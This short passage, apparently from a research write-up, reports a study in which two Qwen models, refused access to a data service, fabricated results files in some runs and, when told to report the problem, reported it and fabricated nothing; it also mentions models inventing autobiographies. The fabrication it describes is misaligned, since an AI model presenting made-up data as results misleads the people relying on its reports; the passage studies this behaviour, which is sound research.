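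Woo and colleagues also asked two Qwen models to write up data from a service that refused them access. Without help, the models wrote a results file anyway in 33% and 50% of runs, and the contents were necessarily made up. When the models received a note saying that retrying could not work and that they should report the problem, they reported it in all 12 runs and fabricated nothing. The test had only six tasks per model, but it suggests that these models invented data partly because they carried on with the task when they should have stopped. Similarly, telling a model that it had no past almost eliminated its invented autobiographies.
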